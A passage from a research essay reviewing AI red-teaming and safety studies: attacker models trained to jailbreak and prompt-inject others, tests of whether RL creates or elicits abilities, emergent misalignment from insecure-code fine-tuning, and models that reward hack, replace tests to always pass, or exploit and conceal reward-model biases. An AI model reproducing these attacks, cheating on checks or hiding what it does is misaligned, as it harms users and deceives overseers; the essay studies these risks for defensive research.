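Some security researchers doubt that this kind of training can solve the problem. When OpenAI described earlier automated red teaming of its web browser, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Fortune (2025) that the method catches obvious failures without changing the underlying situation. He wanted clearer limits on what such systems may do and whose instructions they should obey. The results for GPT-5.6 suggest that training can remove much more than obvious failures, but Eriksen's worry still applies when an attacker can keep trying. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios was below 4% per attempt. If it were exactly 4% and attempts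 were independent, an attacker would have an 87% chance of at least one success in fifty tries. This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI ran the test without its products' other safeguards. Still, it shows why a spending limit on the refund agent would be worth having.

### One model or two

GPT-Red and its defenders are separate models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model plays both roles. The model receives the attacker's instructions and disguises a request, then receives the defender's instructions and answers it. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of these, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

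Liu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the approach. It assumes a judge that scores every answer between −1 and 1, with harmful answers below 0 and a plain refusal at exactly 0. The defender is trained to raise the score and the attacker to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If some prompt produced a harmful answer, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the score below 0, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Every answer at equilibrium is therefore safe. In practice, training only approximates this state, and "safe" means safe according to the judge, which can be wrong.

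The team trained five small open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. In the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of disguised harmful requests fell from 74% to 37% on WildJailbreak, a demanding test. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 95%, comes from undisguised requests, and Llama 3.1 had answered only 6.3% of those before the training. Attacks spread over several messages remained a serious weakness. One such method succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B in 88% of cases before the training and 80% afterwards.

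Liu and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-14B only as a defender, against a fixed collection of attacks. On WildJailbreak, 51% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 37% against the self-play version. The self-play version might have done better because it practised attacking or because it faced attacks that kept changing, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

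When the attacker and defender are separate models, the defender never practises attacking. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained two such models together in a system called AdvGame. They argue that putting both roles in one model mixes opposing aims and might teach the attacker to refuse to write harmful attacks. They also argue that a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is bound to be an unsafe defender.

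In Self-RedTeam, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Paulus and colleagues point out that an attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. So they reward their attacker only when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B. Each figure is the percentage of disguised harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better.

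| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| One model in both roles, from Liu and colleagues | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with an attacker that never improves | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame with an attacker that improves | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

Paulus and colleagues therefore produced a far more robust defender without rewarding it for attacking. But the comparison with Self-RedTeam doesn't prove that separate models are better, because AdvGame also used a different kind of judge and a smoothing technique that steadies training. Much of the advantage disappeared when either of these was removed. Without the smoothing, for example, 49.5% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, which is worse than Self-RedTeam's 41.1%. Nobody has yet compared one model with two while keeping everything else the same.

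Training against the attacker that never improved, which had learned only to write its attacks in the right format, still produced almost nine-tenths of the total improvement, averaged over the three tests (last two rows of the table). A developer nervous about building a strong attacker might settle for that. But the remaining tenth is more valuable than it sounds, because training against the improving attacker roughly halved the number of successful WildJailbreak attacks. The tests also use fixed lists of attacks, so an opponent who adapts might expose a larger difference.

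Some of these models became more robust but complied with fewer harmless requests. After AdvGame training, Llama 3.1 complied with 69.9% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, down from 98.8%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell much less, from 100% to 94.4%.

### Targets and goals that were new to the attacker

AdvGame's attacker could also beat models it had not trained against. With ten tries per harmful request, it succeeded in 55.6% of cases against the original Qwen2.5-7B and 40.9% against Self-RedTeam's version, but only 11.3% against its own training partner. GPT-Red's attacks likewise worked on older models in the GPT-5 family, sometimes nearly twice as often as on newer ones. An attacker trained on strong defenders may therefore be most dangerous to the older models that people still use.

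An attacking model may face new goals as well as new targets. Most earlier attackers were trained only on the kinds of harmful content that standard safety filters recognise, such as offensive language or advice on crime. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to build an attacker that could pursue any goal described in ordinary words.

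The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on one set of goals and kept another set for testing. A larger model turned each goal into detailed examples, ways of disguising the request and a marking scheme. During training, a language model used the marking scheme to judge success. On the test goals, the researchers measured success with separate detection software, so the attacking model could not do well merely by producing output that the training judge favoured.

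The best version succeeded 85% of the time on goals from its training, compared with 34% for the untrained model with the same instructions. On new goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model. Another version, which the team had not ranked first beforehand, reached 38% on the new goals. So the skill carried over, but the gain shrank from 51 percentage points to between 8 and 17. The true gain may be larger, because the automatic process had distorted some of the new goals so badly that every attacker scored zero on them. One small model and two targets are too few to establish how much of the skill carries over in general.

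The NVIDIA team started with a safety-trained model, and it still became an effective attacker. Paulus and colleagues had more trouble with Llama 3.1, which refused to write attacks, so they used a version that did not refuse. A model's tendency to refuse is therefore an unreliable barrier to training it as an attacker.

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, trained an attacker to work across whole conversations, where GPT-Red is weak. One part of the attacker chooses a general approach for the next message, and another writes it. The attacker gets a higher reward when the target's reply is harmful and the attacker's own message looks harmless. It also learns to value messages that could lead to a harmful reply later, even if the immediate reply is innocent. Belaire and colleagues report that it found stronger attacks than other methods did. Like NVIDIA's attacker,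 it trained against fixed targets, so the experiment did not produce a better defender.

### Hacking and manipulation remain untested

These results are evidence that a model can learn to defend without learning to attack. GPT-5.6 and AdvGame's defender became more robust to prompt injection without being rewarded for attacks. But this robustness is only a small part of defence, and much narrower than threat modelling. For example, a model can learn to ignore a planted instruction without learning to list the weak points of a payment system.

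In the two-model design, a separate model learns to attack, and the developer can try to confine it. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases. In the one-model design, the same model learns both roles, so anyone who obtains the defender also obtains a trained attacker and needs only to give it the attacker's instructions. Liu's team supplied copies of Self-RedTeam models to Paulus and colleagues, who published their own code but advised keeping attackers and their outputs in controlled settings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the attacks against less secure models, but think the benefits outweigh this risk.

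The harm such an attacker could do if it escaped depends partly on its other abilities. Wallace and colleagues report no test of whether GPT-Red became better at breaking into computers through software flaws or at manipulating people. The main texts of the papers by Liu, Paulus and Padmakumar and their colleagues report no such test of their attackers either. In the tasks that sound like hacking, the attacker's job was to persuade another model to steal data or produce malicious code.

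There is reason to expect some transfer, because GPT-Red learned to study a target, test an approach, learn from failure and persist, which are all useful skills for a hacker or fraudster. Its attack on the vending-machine agent also relied on impersonation, which works on people. But many of its attacks exploit peculiarities in how language models read text, which people don't share. If attacks fitted to one model often fail on another, they may well fail on people too.

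OpenAI could settle much of this with models it already has. It could give GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same hacking tasks and, in a supervised study, compare how well each deceives volunteers. Any difference would be a fair estimate of what the training added.

The defenders need the same test because GPT-5.6 was exposed to a great many attacks during training, and a model that learns to recognise attacks might also become better at writing them. Nobody can calculate a transfer ratio for any of these experiments without measuring the defenders' attacking ability before and after training.

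## Experiments on whether training creates an ability or draws out a hidden one

GPT-Red kept finding attacks on hard tasks where GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI built it from, stalled. The training may have created an ability that GPT-5.5 lacked, or may only have drawn out one it already had. Withholding such training protects people much less if it only draws out an ability the model already has.

### Counting repeated attempts

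Researchers usually investigate this by letting the untrained model try again and again. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task 1% of the time will probably fail ten times in a row, but it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). A model with a success rate of 0 will fail however many attempts it gets. The table compares these two cases with a trained model that solves the task half the time.

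| Attempts (k) | Trained, p = 50% | Untrained, p = 1% | Untrained, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 0% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0% |

Researchers average pass@k over many tasks and plot it against k for the trained and untrained models. If the curves meet at large k, the untrained model could already solve about as many tasks as the trained one, which suggests that training only drew out an existing ability. If a gap remains, training may have created a new ability.

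No experiment can show that p is exactly 0, since a model that fails 1,000 times in a row might still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Someone also has to recognise the rare success among the failures, which is easier in hacking than in many other fields because an attack either gets into the system or doesn't.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models trained by RL with automatically checked answers. It compared each one with its starting model on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths test called Minerva, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved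 about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Training had apparently made the model favour methods that usually work and lose some that work only occasionally.

A model with 128 tries at a maths problem might guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one test of school maths, the starting model had answered 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, because a guess is unlikely to pass a set of tests. The team concedes that even random text would contain the answer after an astronomical number of attempts, but the starting models needed only a practical number.

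Other work supports the same conclusion for short training runs. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), researchers selected 29 problems that a small maths model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites an experiment in which Karan and Du matched the results of RL without further training, by resampling the original model's answers, guided by its own probabilities. Anyone with the original model and enough computing power could have done the same.

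By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued from their ProRL experiment, published in May 2025, that prolonged RL does expand what a model can solve. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) tested the released ProRL models on 115 competition problems that ProRL's starting model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. With the same number of attempts, the first ProRL model solved 9 (7.8%) and a second, trained for longer, solved 11 (9.6%).

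Even some of these successes could be luck, because the problems were selected based on the starting model's failures. If that model had a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail 1,024 times in a row 36% of the time, and would then have a 64% chance of solving the problem at least once in another 1,024 attempts.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tested two models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. These solved 59% and 66% of the problems that their own starting models had failed to solve. The comparison with RL is rough because the starting models were different, but it suggests that small models can learn the methods these problems need, and that models trained with RL had mostly failed to find them. Training a model on an expert attacker's worked reasoning might therefore give it more new ability than practice would.

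The answer also depends on the task. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) includes results for puzzles that involve colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. ProRL's model solved every puzzle in the basic set at the first attempt. Its starting model solved 14% at the first attempt, 96% within 16 attempts and all of them within 64, so here the training made the model far more reliable but didn't enable it to solve any new puzzles. The paper classes ProRL's effect as an expansion on some other tasks and as a shrinkage on others.

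Longer training has had mixed results since then. According to *BroRL* (2025), ProRL's progress levelled off after about 3,000 training steps, and resumed when the model made 512 attempts at each practice problem instead of 16. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a far larger model, with about a trillion parameters, for 3,600 steps. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success on a single attempt kept climbing. The paper concludes that RL first widens what a model can do and then makes it more reliable. But it also describes the early gains as unlocking dormant patterns in the model, and holds that RL cannot invent techniques missing from the text the model first learned from. If so, even a rise in pass@1024 can come from drawing out a hidden ability that a thousand attempts would not have revealed before RL.

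Average scores can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the overall score did not show the gain. Evaluations for dangerous skills should therefore count newly solved tasks separately, because forgetting ten puzzles does not make a model that has learned one serious exploit any safer.

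*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) plausibly reconciles these results. In its controlled experiments, RL raised pass@128 only when the model's original training had barely covered the task and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's competence. School maths doesn't meet the first condition because the original training text contains so much of it.

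Results from a less common task fit this account. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write precise statements of what must be true when a program finishes, a task close to some defensive work. With 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7% of the problems before RL and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

Security probably includes both kinds of task. Many public sources explain common website flaws, but few explain how to attack a new AI agent or one company's payment system. Training might therefore mostly draw out existing skill with common flaws and create some of the skill needed for unfamiliar targets. This is a guess from other fields, because almost all the evidence on both sides comes from maths and coding, as *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) points out.

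### Tasks with many steps

Most attacks also involve a long series of actions, and the attacker sees the result of each before choosing the next. A model that is capable of every step can still find it practically impossible to complete the whole attack. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and an untrained model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the attack about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13. None of the steps is new to the model, but before training, getting the whole attack out of it would have taken too many attempts to be practical.

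In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on tasks such as programming and database queries. Unlike the models in Yue's study, their trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, but they were no better at choosing individual actions. When the team put a trained and an untrained model in the same position, the trained one chose the better action 47% of the time in programming and 43% in a navigation game.

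The trained model was much better at recovering from mistakes. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose the better next action about two-thirds of the time in both settings. It then completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model. Its lead shrank when a task allowed only a few actions, presumably because it had fewer chances to recover.

Evidence from search tools is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. Within 64 attempts, the trained model answered 81 of 100 questions and the untrained model answered 77. Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion, but the trained model answered only five questions that the untrained model missed, and missed one that the untrained model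 answered. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. *KARL* (2026) makes a similar claim about a search agent. The trained agent's best result in two attempts beat its starting model's best in sixteen, but sixteen attempts are too few to establish that the starting model lacked the ability.

### Models with a skill hidden on purpose

Researchers can't usually check whether a model already had an ability before training. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained the models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

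On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds, and sometimes skills behind a different password.

One example is far too little to teach a model to program, so such a quick recovery is good evidence that the skill was already there. The amount of training a model needs before it shows a skill can therefore serve as another test alongside pass@k. The less it needs, the more likely it is that the training only elicited the skill. The experiment also shows that a gap that remains at large k doesn't, on its own, prove that training created an ability, because a locked model imitates a weak one on every attempt, and hundreds of attempts without the password might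 never reveal the skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues count an ability as present if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they exclude prompts that supply the ability. For example, a prompt may ask a model to translate French as a professional would, but it may not include a French dictionary.

Poor demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the hidden performance, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning could often recover most of it if the researchers could recognise good answers and the model started from reasonable examples. Evaluators might therefore fail to elicit an attacking skill that exceeds their own. The locks were artificial, and an ability that a model fails to show for some other reason might be harder to recover.

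### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

Refusals can hide an ability in much the same way as a password can. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

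They first used RL to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, until it almost never refused. This gave them a fairer baseline, because the model would now answer but had no extra training in biology or hacking. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They compared these with the original model, other companies' open-weight models and o3, a stronger OpenAI model.

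The biology version learned to use a web browser and trained on specialist material, including laboratory procedures in which o3 had inserted mistakes. Its scores rose substantially on many tests. On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the human expert baseline. Comparing only those two scores would greatly overstate what the model had learned. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browser, though they think the model's knowledge of biology also improved. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

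The cyber version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a planted weakness to find a hidden piece of text. The original model had never refused such challenges, so training could not raise its score by removing refusals. Training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0 without hints. The team also tried other methods, such as fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions, and none added more than four percentage points. Most failures had little to do with security. For example, the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches.

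The trained versions scored below o3 on almost every test. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither had reached the "High" level of risk.

The cyber result is weak evidence that security training can't create an ability. OpenAI had already used RL extensively to train gpt-oss in general skills such as programming, which may have left little for training on 264 puzzles to add. The study did not measure how much of the model's hacking skill came from that earlier training. The puzzles also included no undiscovered flaws in real software, and a stronger model might learn more from the same practice.

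The team also estimated how much repeated attempts alone could help an attacker. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so they replaced k in the formula with k^α, where an α below 1 means that each extra attempt adds less. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would count as 10, and a model with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed 10% of the time instead of 63%. From the actual results, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

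Training that only makes an existing ability more reliable can still be dangerous. An attacker searching public code on his own computer could make hundreds of attempts, but that many failures on a company's live network would probably get him detected. If he gets only one try, a model that succeeds half the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 1% of the time, even if both would eventually succeed with more tries.

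More recent security studies do not settle the question. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that RL raised scores on two tests about cyber threats by 5.8 and 9.7 percentage points, but RL could have done this by creating an ability or by drawing out a hidden one. The same training raised scores on two tests of general question-answering by 36 and 45 points, so it probably taught the model more about answering questions than about security.

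*Mastermind* (2026) describes a design that could be more informative. It uses RL to find better strategies for reproducing real software vulnerabilities, but leaves the model that carries out those strategies unchanged. If that model then succeeds more often, it probably already had the necessary skills, unless the strategies give away the solution.

### GPT-Red's lead on hard tasks

GPT-Red's results favour the view that training created an ability, though not decisively. In OpenAI's test, both GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 could choose which of the ten tasks to work on and carry lessons from one attempt to the next. GPT-Red's lead on the hard tasks grew as the attackers did more work, whereas more work should have helped GPT-5.5 catch up if it had merely been less reliable. Wallace and colleagues also found that GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 in the competition scenarios when both had tested their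 drafts on the defender the same number of times.

Other evidence also suggests that training created GPT-Red's ability. OpenAI used far more computing power to train GPT-Red than light elicitation would need. Prompt injection is a fairly new attack, so GPT-5.5's original training text probably contained little about it. GPT-Red's persistence also resembles the skill at recovering from mistakes that Zhu's team found in their trained models.

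However, OpenAI ran each attacker only three times. If GPT-5.5 could solve a task in one run out of ten, it would fail all three runs 73% of the time. A long run also can't replace many fresh ones, because an attacker that starts with a bad idea can get stuck on it. The baseline was a frozen copy of GPT-5.5, and if it sometimes declined to write an attack, part of GPT-Red's lead would come from being more willing to write attacks rather than more able.

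OpenAI could resolve most of this question by removing GPT-5.5's refusals and giving it several hundred fresh runs at the hard tasks that GPT-Red solved. It could then repeat the test after fine-tuning GPT-5.5 on a few successful attacks from unrelated tasks. If GPT-5.5 caught up in either test, GPT-Red's training had mainly elicited an existing ability. If it stayed far behind in both, the training had probably created a new one. The result could also be mixed, since a few examples might teach GPT-5.5 the fake chain-of-thought attack without making it as persistent as GPT-Red.

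## Experiments that teach models about exploits and failures in text

Training a model on thousands of descriptions of attacks may teach it more about attacks, but it may also make the model behave more like someone who carries them out. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by training models on text about exploits and failures and then checking how they behave on other tasks. Some also changed the text's stated purpose while keeping most of its content, to see whether explaining the purpose makes the training safer.

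### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming exercises in which the assistant always answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the assistant did not warn them about the flaws. Afterwards the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, because training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced other, worse kinds. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model.

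The team also ran two control experiments. In one, the assistant answered with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure answers, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither version produced broad misalignment, so the flaws in the code can't have been enough to cause it. Supplying flaws on request for a class doesn't suggest malice, but Betley's team suggested that an assistant that adds flaws to someone's program without saying so appears malicious, and that the model learns to act like that kind of assistant.

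A later test by some of the same researchers makes this result less encouraging for anyone who wants to teach a model about attacks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the classroom version. They asked each copy eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers per question. With the ordinary wording, almost none of the answers were misaligned. The share rose to 7.1% when the researchers surrounded each question with text like that in the training requests, in which the user was preparing materials for a class and had only legitimate purposes. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording.

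The result varies between models. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time under the same conditions. Where the misbehaviour does occur, it matters particularly for security tools, because people who ask them for an example of an attack often explain that it is for a class or an authorised test. The wording that triggers the misbehaviour could therefore appear in everyday requests.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed the original insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the ordinary questions. But when instructed to format their answers as Python code, models trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. A developer who tested only the ordinary questions would have concluded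 that adding harmless conversations had solved the problem.

Harmless training worked much better when it came afterwards. The researchers took copies of GPT-4o trained only on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of their answers were then misaligned. That is still ten times the rate without the instruction, but it suggests that the order of training matters a good deal.

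In all of these experiments, the assistant in the training examples wrote flawed code. None of the versions showed the assistant identifying the flaw, explaining who could use it and proposing a repair, as a threat model would.

### Security training data with the warnings added

*Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025), a University of Kent study, used material closer to a real security course. Its 54,928 pairs of instructions and responses describe attacks step by step but contain no working harmful code. About a third concern malware and a quarter phishing and other ways of deceiving people. The researchers fine-tuned four small open-weight models on this data and tested them with garak, an automated tool that tries thousands of hostile prompts.

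They then had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite every pair, keeping the technical content but adding warnings about misuse, a statement of the legal limits and an explanation of how defenders use the information. They fine-tuned fresh copies of the four models on the rewritten pairs. The table gives the percentage of prompt-injection tests that each model failed.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After the original data | After the reworded data |
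|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1 | 68.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6 | 63.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8 | 71.4 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5 | 72.0 | 4.2 |

The other six test categories showed a similar pattern. Fine-tuning on the original data made every model much worse, and fine-tuning on the reworded data left it slightly safer than before. The exception was misinformation, where models trained on the reworded data failed slightly more often than the models without fine-tuning.

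The cause of the damage is less clear, because the study reports no comparison with models fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless text. ElZemity and colleagues cite earlier work in which even benign fine-tuning weakened a model's safety. Some of the tests also have little to do with malice. Mistral's failure rate rose from 21.1% to 64.5% in a category that includes questions about prime numbers. Training on text about malware probably did the model some general harm, or taught it to answer everything with confidence.

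The recovery, too, could be due to the warnings DeepSeek-R1 added or to its rewriting of the rest of the text, since cleaner or more careful prose might have helped by itself. The group could test this by having DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the data without adding precautions.

It is also unclear how much the models learned from the reworded data. In *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), the same group reported that models fine-tuned on the original data scored up to 92.50% on CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge. The later study gives failure rates and response times for the reworded data but no CyberMetric score, so its claim that the rewording preserved the models' technical usefulness still needs testing. The method resembles the lessons on law and ethics in the Calgary virus course, except that here they come with every exercise. The later study also found that the method had a large effect on behaviour,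 whereas nobody measured the effect of the lessons at Calgary.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

A threat model of an AI system also describes how AI systems themselves misbehave. Models learn partly by absorbing claims about the world, including claims about models. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such claims affect behaviour in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of documents about reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. One set described Claude as reward hacking whenever it gets the chance, and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set contained a worked example of a hack, and both used terms such as "reward" about equally often.

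The researchers further trained several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that gave them an incentive to cheat. For instance, a task might ask for a glowing review of a phone, which a model could exaggerate to score higher. In the largest model of one series, the rate of reward hacking was 4.7% before this training, 9.1% after training on the documents in which Claude cheats, and 3.5% after training on the other set. In Claude Haiku, a smaller model, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Two models in the series were exceptions, as one did not cheat more after the first set and the smallest did not cheat less after the second.

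A more serious form of cheating remained very rare. The researchers showed Haiku the program that would grade its code, which had a flaw that let Haiku replace the test with one that always passes. Haiku tried this in 0.02% of cases without training on the documents and in 0.09% after training on the set in which Claude cheats.

Both sets of documents discussed reward hacking at length, so the topic alone did not determine the direction of the change. But the documents in which Claude behaves well also stated that Anthropic's training tasks are completely secure and that following the user's intention earns the most reward, while the other set stated the opposite. A model might therefore have cheated less because it had learned that cheating fails, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of how Claude was portrayed.

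Even the well-behaved set had a small unwanted effect. The largest model's private notes contained reasoning about how to earn reward in 0.5% of cases before training, 2.2% after training on that set and 7.3% after training on the other. Hu and colleagues attributed the well-behaved set's effect to documents that discussed maximising reward in order to recommend good behaviour.

Most of the harm disappeared when the team gave the models training closer to what Anthropic normally uses to teach them to be good assistants. Attempts to replace the test fell to zero or nearly zero, though in some cases the models still flattered users slightly more. Another experiment suggests the documents could have a hidden effect. The team took models that seemed well-behaved after this training and rewarded them for cheating on a simple set of tasks. All of them learned to cheat, but those that had read that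 Claude cheats reasoned about reward far more often. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and note that they used an unrealistic amount of text, all at the end of the first stage of training.

The forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* treats this result as a reason not to publish descriptions of how AI might go wrong, in case future models act them out. But the experiment showed only that documents stating as fact that a model cheats made cheating more common, while documents that discuss cheating and say the model never does it usually made it less common. A good threat model describes the conditions under which cheating could happen and what would prevent it, without stating that the model cheats or that it never does.

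### Building a model from scratch on different stories

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough version of this experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge quantity of text. The researchers compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters whose pretraining text differed in its coverage of AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

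The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action that would give the AI some advantage. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The rest tested whether what a model learned from the documents also affected its choices in situations they didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

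| Text used in pretraining | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a score of 51% shows no clear preference for misaligned actions. The extra bad stories had no effect on the other scenarios. The good stories had a much stronger effect, which carried over to those scenarios.

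The good stories are also the most relevant part for threat modelling, because many describe an AI that considers the harmful action, sees why it is tempting and rejects it. The model trained on them had far more discussion of how AI can go wrong in its training data than the model with that discussion removed, yet it chose the misaligned action less than a third as often. Training on text about failures evidently need not make a model more likely to commit them, at least if the text also shows somebody deciding against them.

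These differences partly survived the models' later training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read the good stories. The model that had read extra bad stories chose it less often than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make it easier for later training to correct. But when they added bad stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. As with the insecure code, what a model learns last seems to affect its behaviour more.

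The tests had models choose between two written options, which is very different from acting, and Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for realistic tests. They could also do only one training run of each kind. The good stories did not protect models against emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned them on narrow bad examples. On this evidence, developers who train a model on good stories still need to worry about its later training data.

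### When training rewards the exploit

The experiments with documents only describe exploits to the model, but others also reward it for using them. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model. A reward model scores answers during training in place of human judges, and like them it has biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that flatter the user. The team taught the model about a list of these biases and trained it to exploit some of them and to conceal what it was doing. The model then also exploited biases on the list that it had not practised exploiting.

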